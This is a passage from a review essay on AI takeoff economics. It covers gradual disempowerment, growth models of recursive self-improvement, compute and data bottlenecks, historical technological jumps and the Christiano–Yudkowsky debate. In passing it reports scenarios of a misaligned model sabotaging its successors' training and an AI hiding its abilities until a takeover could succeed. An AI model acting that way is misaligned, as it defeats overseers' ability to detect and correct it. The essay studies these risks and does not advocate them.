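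Poor countries could have the most to lose. They have traditionally caught up with rich ones by importing machinery and know-how that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel point out that full automation removes this route. A national government can tax people who gain from AI and pay people who lose, but Korinek notes that no well-established institution does this between countries on a large scale. A takeoff that made the United States much richer could leave a garment worker in Bangladesh with no job and no claim on the proceeds.

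Ownership also affects what people use AI for. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats distribution as part of how an economy produces things, because two identical AI systems can do very different amounts of good depending on who owns them and who has access.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose power without any AI system or group of people trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and economies serve people largely because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI replaced people in these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted.

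Competition would drive the change. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide, and a country that insisted on human officers might fear losing a war to one that didn't. Parents and students would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, so human workers would fall behind even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice this and still fail to stop it, because companies that grew rich on AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

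In the milder version, people stay rich by today's standards but have less and less say in what happens. Elections continue, but AI systems draft the laws and politicians rely on AI to explain them. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so people can't afford necessities even though the economy is wealthy. Neither version requires a jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that disobeys its instructions.

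Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and giving people the money, could make the political problem worse. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, but it gains power over them if they depend on its payments. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their rulers can often ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

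Norway is one exception to this precedent. It earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a large unearned income if they exist before the money arrives, but it doesn't show that they could survive once the state no longer needed people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption about a process lasting decades, because mass unemployment could bring to power governments that restrict AI, or a financial crash could stop companies from paying for it. People might get several chances to change course, but they would have to take one while they still had enough influence.

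A small group seeking power could exploit the same weakness on purpose. Even the most brutal dictators have needed police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove that check and let a government stop protests before they grew. The group might start in government or in a company that dominated the AI market. Korinek thinks one company or a handful could dominate that market, because advanced AI requires enormous computing power, data and expertise. The rulers could pay everyone a generous income and still never have to give up power.

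### Many AI systems and no winner

There may never be a single winner. In a comment on *The Problem*, one reader predicted that enormous numbers of AIs, built to hundreds of designs, would be organised into competing firms. On this view, markets and bureaucracies already get useful results from selfish people, and could do the same with AI systems that don't care about human welfare.

Other readers gave reasons to doubt that competition would protect people. Copies of the same few models might share goals and cooperate against everyone else. Even if they didn't, they could legally take people's property through manipulative advertising, contracts with clever small print, and lobbying to change the rules. Businesses also compete for customers who have money, and most people get their money by working, so they could lose that protection if AI replaced their labour. One commenter on *The Problem*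 observed that capitalism has been much harder on animals, since people want their land but have little use for their labour.

The outcome in this world would depend heavily on law. People could live well among much cleverer AI systems if courts enforced contracts and people kept their shares, savings and votes. But if AI-run firms gained control of the courts or legislatures, legal ownership would be worth very little.

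The table compares conditions after each outcome has occurred. Economic questions disappear only in the first and last rows, and the first row assumes that everyone gets a secure share.

| Outcome | Does jobs policy still matter? | Do ownership and political rights still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance with secure sharing | No | Hardly, as long as the sharing lasts |
| Labour loses its value and capital owners keep the income | Less than income support does | Yes, they decide who has an income |
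| A small group holds lasting power | Only if the group still needs workers | Yes, but most people can no longer change them |
| People gradually lose influence | Yes, because work gives people bargaining power | Yes, while people can still use them |
| Many AI systems compete and none wins | Yes, if people can still earn a living wage | Yes, people depend on courts to protect them |
| Extinction or permanent AI control | No | No |

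## What growth models say about sudden self-improvement

Good's argument leaves open whether each improvement in AI would bring the next one sooner. Economists already had equations for a similar question about whole economies, where richer societies can support more researchers but earlier researchers have found the easy ideas. Over the past decade, economists and AI researchers have adapted those equations to AI that does its own research.

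### The core model

Picture an AI company whose models have just become able to do all of its research. It gets no new chips, so it can improve only its software, which here includes algorithms, training methods and code. Progress then goes round in a loop:

1. AI models do research that makes the software more efficient.
2. More efficient software gets more research out of the same chips. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers.
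3. The larger workforce improves the software again.
4. Each improvement takes more work to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first.

The growing workforce speeds progress up, and the shortage of easy ideas slows it down. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, or r. This is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research ever put into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient. If r is one half, the company has to quadruple the total to double the software's efficiency.

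So for the software to double once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the company now has twice as many researchers to do that work. Compared with the previous doubling, the time needed is therefore

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^−(1−1/r)

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades.

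Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach the same condition from a more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study growth in whole economies:

dS/dt = c × L^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of the software, dS/dt is how fast it improves, L is research labour and c is a constant. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The faster ideas get harder to find, the higher β is. Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S, so the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

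Ideas have also become harder to find in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, and those fields have needed many more researchers to keep up the same pace of progress. Drug companies had to hire the extra chemists, whereas better AI software does AI research itself, so the same equation can give a very different result for AI.

### A worked example

Suppose the software's efficiency first doubles in six months, research labour grows in proportion to that efficiency, and researchers don't become less productive when they work in parallel (so λ is 1). Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

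| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 26 months | 3 weeks |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 38 months | 2 months |
| 1 | The same | 60 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 148 months | 29 months |

With r at 1.5, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.8, then 3.8, and so on. However many there are, their total never exceeds about 29 months, or 4.8 times the length of the first. With r at 1.2, the limit is about 55 months, or 9.2 times the first. Taken literally, the model implies that the software would be infinitely efficient by then, which is called a finite-time singularity. This is an idealisation, because no software can get unlimited work out of a chip. As Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

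The table also shows that r can be above 1 without very sudden improvement. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes more than three years. That is enough time for an election and several rounds of legislation, though perhaps not for a treaty.

A sudden burst doesn't require r to be above 1, either. Automation might give the company so many new researchers that the first doubling took two weeks instead of six months. Ten doublings would then take about 49 weeks even with r at 0.8. Progress would slow throughout that year, but regulators would still have little time to act. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on the size of the first jump as well as on whether progress keeps accelerating.

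Losses from working in parallel also matter. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers made progress only one and a half times as fast, while r stayed at 1.5. Each doubling would then take 0.87 times as long as the last, instead of 0.79, so the company's progress would still accelerate, but less sharply.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort grow in a given field. If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is about 2.

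Eth and Davidson made this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). They expected progress to jump soon after AI could do all AI research, because a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. To see whether progress would then keep accelerating, they compared the growth of software efficiency in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. Efficiency had probably grown faster, which puts r above 1. They concluded that the first systems able to automate AI research might create far more advanced ones within months, without new chips.

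Chan and colleagues updated the case in a September 2026 paper. Eth and Davidson are among its 22 authors, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work. The others include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues first estimate the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models, which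 may be optimistic.

For r, they use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. From these Chan and colleagues work out how soon AI progress could become ten times as fast as it is today:

1. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate is proportional to S^0.39.
2. Each doubling of the software therefore raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
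3. The growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.
4. At the recent pace, the first doubling takes about 4.5 months. Nine doublings then take about 17 months.

At that point, AI companies would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. Most people would call this an intelligence explosion.

The figure of 17 months looks more precise than it is. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three areas. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, whereas economists usually assume that extra researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. Ramez Naam, one of the sceptics whose views Smith summarises, thinks that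 swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, which would be a reason to lower λ further. But Chan and colleagues start the calculation from today's pace, so they leave out any jump in pace when millions of automated researchers first get to work.

They also list ways the estimates of r could be wrong. AI companies were buying far more chips during the years the estimates cover, and some apparent software progress may have depended on those chips. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so r could be higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each area, so their results depend on how they defined those areas. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the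 growth they are now trying to predict.

### What could slow the loop

Even if r is above 1, automated researchers could run short of something other than ideas, and the most disputed candidate is computing power (compute). Most of the compute AI companies use for research goes into experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. If a company suddenly had 20 million researchers and the same chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to run experiments.

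How much this matters depends on whether developers can learn enough from small experiments. They can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. But some improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help a great deal in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues don't know whether experiments have to grow that way.

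Better software doesn't automatically solve this problem. It reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also increases the effective size of the best models, so researchers may need to test their ideas at a larger effective scale. If these effects cancel out, the company can run only as many useful experiments as before unless it buys more chips, which would make it depend on factories, power stations and planning permission. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

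A shortage of data could also slow progress. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts by seeing which ones succeed. AI research is similar because models can quickly test whether a change to some code helps. Biology is much less suited to this approach because its experiments are slow.

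Some research tasks may also resist automation. Cunningham and colleagues consider a program with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts use the same amount of compute and AI makes one a thousand times as efficient, the whole program becomes almost twice as efficient, and improving that part further makes almost no difference. They expect such progress to come in "growth spurts". AI would quickly improve whatever is easy to check, such as the speed of code, then stall until it could also help with harder problems, such as designing a new kind of model.

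At first, a spurt would look the same as the start of an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite a model covering both software and hardware in which sufficiently fast automation can still cause explosive growth, even though some tasks are hard to automate. But they lack evidence about which tasks will be hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow down the rest.

The last obstacle is that a large training run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If runs still took three months by then, each new model would have to be about 60 times as efficient as the last to keep up. Developers could get round this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training or, as Eth and Davidson proposed in 2025, by using efficiency gains to shorten the runs. It is unclear how far either approach can go.

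### Generation time

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this last obstacle changes the mathematics of an explosion as well as its speed. In Jones's equation, an improvement feeds back into research immediately. But real improvements come in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time.

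Suppose a model's ability starts at 2 and each generation adds the square of the current level. The next four generations reach 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each generation takes three months, ability grows more than a millionfold in a year. That is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite on every date. If the same improvements fed back continuously, ability would reach infinity halfway through the first generation.

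A true singularity requires infinitely many rounds of self-improvement before some fixed date, so the time each round takes has to approach zero. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described such a case in 1985. AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. By the end of the fourth year, they have completed infinitely many doublings.

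The generation time also has to fall quickly enough. If the generations took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit, so infinitely many generations could never be completed by any date. Ord proves that a singularity requires only that the generation times have a finite sum and the gains an infinite one. Even tiny, shrinking gains are therefore enough if their sum is still infinite and the generations shorten fast enough, but enormous gains can't make up for generations that shorten too slowly.

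Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might take only seconds to rewrite its own instructions and tools, but it can improve only so much this way if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. Each of these times could probably get much shorter before reaching a minimum.

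If so, an explosion would start with AI progressing at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the research and the loop gets shorter, that rate would climb. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress would settle at a much higher rate, then level off as the remaining improvements run out. The hardware, the type of algorithm or the training data could stop progress well short of the limits of intelligence, so a completed explosion might leave AI less powerful than people who talk about superintelligence often assume.

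A takeoff could still be very fast without a singularity. Ord points out that even if AI made progress ten times as fast as human researchers could, with no further acceleration, companies would complete a decade of AI research, at the human pace, every year.

Ord's results also imply that no finite run of measurements can show whether AI is heading for a singularity unless people assume the form of the growth equation in advance. If a model's score grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, an observer using the standard equation would infer that a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would never be one. Some scores can even reach infinity without much happening. METR's time horizon, for instance, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A model that never failed at the kind of task METR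 uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even though the company gets no more people or chips. This is a weaker condition than progress becoming infinite, and the acceleration could be temporary, but a software-driven explosion could not happen without it.

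They divide the loop into three links and ask how strongly each result responds to a 1% increase in its cause:

- research effort makes software more efficient (this response is similar to r, though research effort here includes compute);
- more efficient software makes models more capable;
- more capable models increase research effort.

The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three responses. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own. If any one response is very weak, the other two have to be very strong to bring the product above 1.

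They have reasonable data for the first two links. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the response in the first link is about 1. For the second link, they measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to put models on a common scale. A one-point gain is about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, and requires software that is roughly 15% more efficient. The loop therefore keeps going only if a model that is one point better raises research productivity by at least 15%.

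Cunningham and colleagues could only roughly estimate this third link. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers thought Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

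That conclusion is sensible, but modest changes in the assumptions could reverse it. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. If engineers were only twice as productive, the average would be about 4%. The threshold is also uncertain. The highest estimate of software efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year, instead of threefold. If that estimate is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already have been strong enough to exceed it.

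*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), a paper for the research organisation GovAI, quantifies this uncertainty. In the paper's model, more capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI does more work on the tasks it can already do. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. People would still have to do the tasks that cheap but limited AI couldn't, and a company couldn't afford enough AI that was capable but expensive.

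Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion, but that efficiency is so close to the threshold that it could fall on either side. When he ran the model many times with plausible values for each unknown, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other unknown. The 49% is not quite a forecast, because any errors in the model affect it too. But it suggests that anyone who is confident either way must be relying on something other than past trends.

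In a November 2026 analysis that Smith summarises, the sceptical economists Garicano and Imas find that AI progress has accelerated even though each unit of progress has required more research spending. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

An explosion is still possible even if ideas keep getting harder to find. In the worked example with r at 1.5, every doubling takes about 1.6 times as much work as the last, but progress accelerates because the workforce doubles. An explosion would not happen if the required work grew faster than the workforce that AI supplies. Spending on human researchers and chips can show that progress is getting more expensive, but not whether automated researchers could keep up.

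Garicano and Imas's finding is stronger evidence against an explosion if most of the extra money is being spent on chips. Better software can multiply the number of automated researchers, but it can't make the chips they need for experiments. If compute makes up most of the cost of further progress, a company's pace will depend on how fast it can raise money and build data centres. A takeoff could still happen, since more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, but it would probably be slow.

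### How much would reach the rest of the economy

Fast progress in AI research may not bring fast progress in everything else. The skills that speed up AI research are mostly ones that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster or a training run cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in these narrow skills than in the broad ones that matter to most employers. Progress might be fast in software, games and mathematics but stay slow in messier kinds of work.

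In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones expects such gaps to slow growth even if machines eventually do everything people can. He calls the slowest parts of a process its "weak links". A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. US growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity and computers. Jones thinks AI could well raise that rate, but gradually. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

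An intelligence explosion in software could therefore begin while most people still had ordinary jobs, as in the fast takeoff that Cotra describes. Chan and colleagues take an explosion very seriously, and they think worries about those jobs would still be relevant if one happened. They expect it to increase risk in three ways. The first is that dangers would arrive sooner, including labour market disruption, cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control over AI. Society would have less time to adapt, especially where defences depend on physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it one person at a time.

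They also expect people to lose oversight of AI research as they do less of it. Fewer people would have the chance or the expertise to spot a problem, and a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successors. The remaining danger is that checks on power would weaken. Courts, rival companies and other states can't restrain someone who can vastly out-think them, and a lead of a few months might become decisive if a company or a government made years of progress in that time. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency plans for all of this, including large effects on the labour market.

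### The missing measurements

Strong acceleration is possible in all the models. They differ on whether it will happen because their authors have to guess at the same few facts, most of which only AI companies know. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI models to do research, rather than on staff or experiments. Without that data, nobody outside the companies can tell how fast total research effort is growing, which is needed to estimate r today. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

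The best way to find out whether compute would hold automated researchers back is an experiment. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then see which teams made more progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version in which AI models supply the extra labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A sudden takeoff driven by software would look considerably more likely if they thought that extra researchers alone would help nearly as much as both together. If they thought that extra researchers would mostly wait for chips, the takeoff would look more gradual, limited by how fast companies could add computing power.

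## The historical record and the case for calling a takeoff a black swan

The growth models don't settle whether a takeoff is likely, so many people judge by history instead. Technologies usually improve gradually, and a weaker version nearly always comes before a strong one. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for most of a century before anyone used one to pull a train. Judged by this record, a leap from roughly human ability to superintelligence within months would be a rare exception, so sceptics can treat it as a black swan.

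### How often technologies jump

The most thorough search for exceptions is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, which last substantially updated it in 2020. The group gathered reports of sudden progress from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, to whom it offered a bounty. For each report, the researchers chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures. They then extended the earlier trend, as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years ahead of it each new record was. Suppose a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, so the invention was 95 years early.

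AI Impacts counted a jump as moderate if it equalled 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equalled at least 100. It called a jump robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new result departed from it. This judgement was subjective, but it was necessary because missing data can make a jump look larger than it was. For example, two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins look more than a thousand years ahead of their time, perhaps only because the figures for earlier machines are missing.

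The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 38 trends. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 years |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 years |
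| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude that people could make an object reach | 230 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of the longest bridge span | More than 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 years |
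| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 years |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Some of these inventions were much less useful than one would expect from the figures. Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month, and so slowly that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. An AI model could similarly leap ahead on one benchmark without employers noticing much difference.

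Other jumps happened because steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could set a transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then planes were far faster than ships, so the record for the fastest crossing jumped all at once. Grace thinks people who compared the trends for rockets and planes could also have predicted the missile's jump. AI might cross a similar threshold. Models could get steadily better at research for years while still needing a person to step in every few hours. If they then became reliable enough to work alone, research could speed up abruptly, although anyone tracking their reliability would have had some warning.

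Many famous inventions caused no clear jump in progress. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling fast before penicillin came into wide use, and telecommunications capacity grew smoothly from 1840 to 2015. AI Impacts checked only two trends in AI. Computer chess improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

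On average, each of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or roughly 1% per decade. This is probably too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts deliberately looked where it suspected jumps. Twelve of its trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the paper guesses, the share would be 8%. Still, large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress AI Impacts measured, so they matter more than their rarity suggests.

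Somebody who knew nothing about AI except that it was a technology could reasonably expect no century-sized jump in the next ten years. But a fast takeoff could happen without such a jump if progress sped up enormously. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had sharply changed pace at least once. The intensity of artificial light, for instance, went from growing about half a percent a year to growing an average of 90% a year over 65 years, mostly because of lasers. She presents this count as a quick observation that needs checking, and it also depends on how AI Impacts chose its trends. Still, changes of pace appear to be much more common than a search for jumps alone would suggest.

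None of the 38 technologies did research on its own improvement, either. Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight. Somebody who extrapolated the trend in 1944 would have been wrong by a factor of thousands, and more data about gunpowder wouldn't have helped. Physicists who knew about fission had much better evidence. Similarly, the rarity of past jumps is weak evidence about what a self-improvement loop would do, compared with evidence about the loop itself. The record does justify asking for good evidence that the loop is strong, because people often expect a revolution from an invention that turns out to continue the trend.

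### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Christiano has made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued with him about it online in September 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their dispute.

Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He argues that people who can build a remarkable machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a bit earlier, and that it would already have been valuable. If some AI system could improve itself explosively in a day, years earlier another could have done it in a month, and that one would have started the takeoff. Christiano also expects competition to smooth out progress, because by the time companies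 are spending enormous sums on AI, they will have found most of the easy ways to make it ten times as useful.

Yudkowsky agrees that powerful machines have forerunners but doubts that the forerunners have proportionate effects. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful plane, but these weren't slightly slower versions of it. Yudkowsky also says nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. He thinks the decisive AI system could come from a line of research where nobody had invested much, even if companies were spending billions on AI in general.

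The nuclear pile is Yudkowsky's best example because its threshold is sharp. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to have a similar threshold, and the growth models contain one, where r equals 1.

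How sudden the change feels depends on how long a generation lasts. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. At three months each, 10,000 generations of AI models would take 2,500 years, though each would presumably improve by far more than 0.1%. Christiano similarly replies to Yudkowsky that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so it will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Perhaps AI would make the whole field twice as fast, then double its speed again six months later, and again three months after that. This would still be runaway growth, but it would start at a pace people could follow.

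Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is human evolution. Human brains are much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans build spaceships. The changes that separate the two species took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the history of AI since 1955 followed the same proportions, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year.

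Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring an enormous gain that nothing had previously favoured. AI companies want useful models from the start, so they shouldn't miss gains like that for long. Yudkowsky answers that evolution wasn't selecting early humans for nuclear physics either. Brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be good at physics too, so a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. The human case shows that such leaps are possible, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how likely the next one is.

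Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether economic output would give warning of a takeoff. Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at about its usual rate until AI kills everyone. He argues that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rules and bureaucracy behind the rest of the delay would also hold back merely useful AI. An AI system planning a takeover might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed. If Yudkowsky is right, workers might see no major disruption before a takeoff, whereas they would go through years of it in Christiano's scenario.

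Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a test of their views. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky conceded that a boom clearly caused by AI would seem to confirm Christiano's view. Christiano would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems repeatedly went straight from no value to enormous value, or if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky had more trouble naming anything that people could observe in time.

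They also discussed a bet on Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Because his view allowed both outcomes, either one would give it little support. Coding models have since spread much faster than Christiano's sketch implied, but through a long series of releases, most of them somewhat better than the last. Each man could cite part of that history as evidence for his view.

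Astral Codex Ten compares the exchange to a game of tennis in which Christiano and Yudkowsky hit analogies back and forth. Christiano cites computers, ships and the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky cites nuclear bombs, human evolution and the Go program AlphaGo. History has enough examples to support nearly any conclusion if people can choose which ones resemble AI. Even Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, was far from treating a fast takeoff as a remote possibility. He gave it about a one-in-three chance at the time.

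### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a stronger argument for a low probability in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He begins with how extreme the hypothesis's claims are. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Growth would also have to continue until machines were far more intelligent than people. Chalmers imagines a system that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

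Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim, by which he means one with a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Showing that such growth is possible, or that nothing rules it out, is therefore not enough. He gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one.
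- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, however fast the rest becomes.
- Physical limits get in the way. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much energy through a chip before it overheats.
- Much more computing power may bring only a little more intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

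Thorstad then argues that the leading defences of the hypothesis are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability led to the computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Bostrom assumes that computers had been doubling in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort needed to keep chips improving at their usual pace rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

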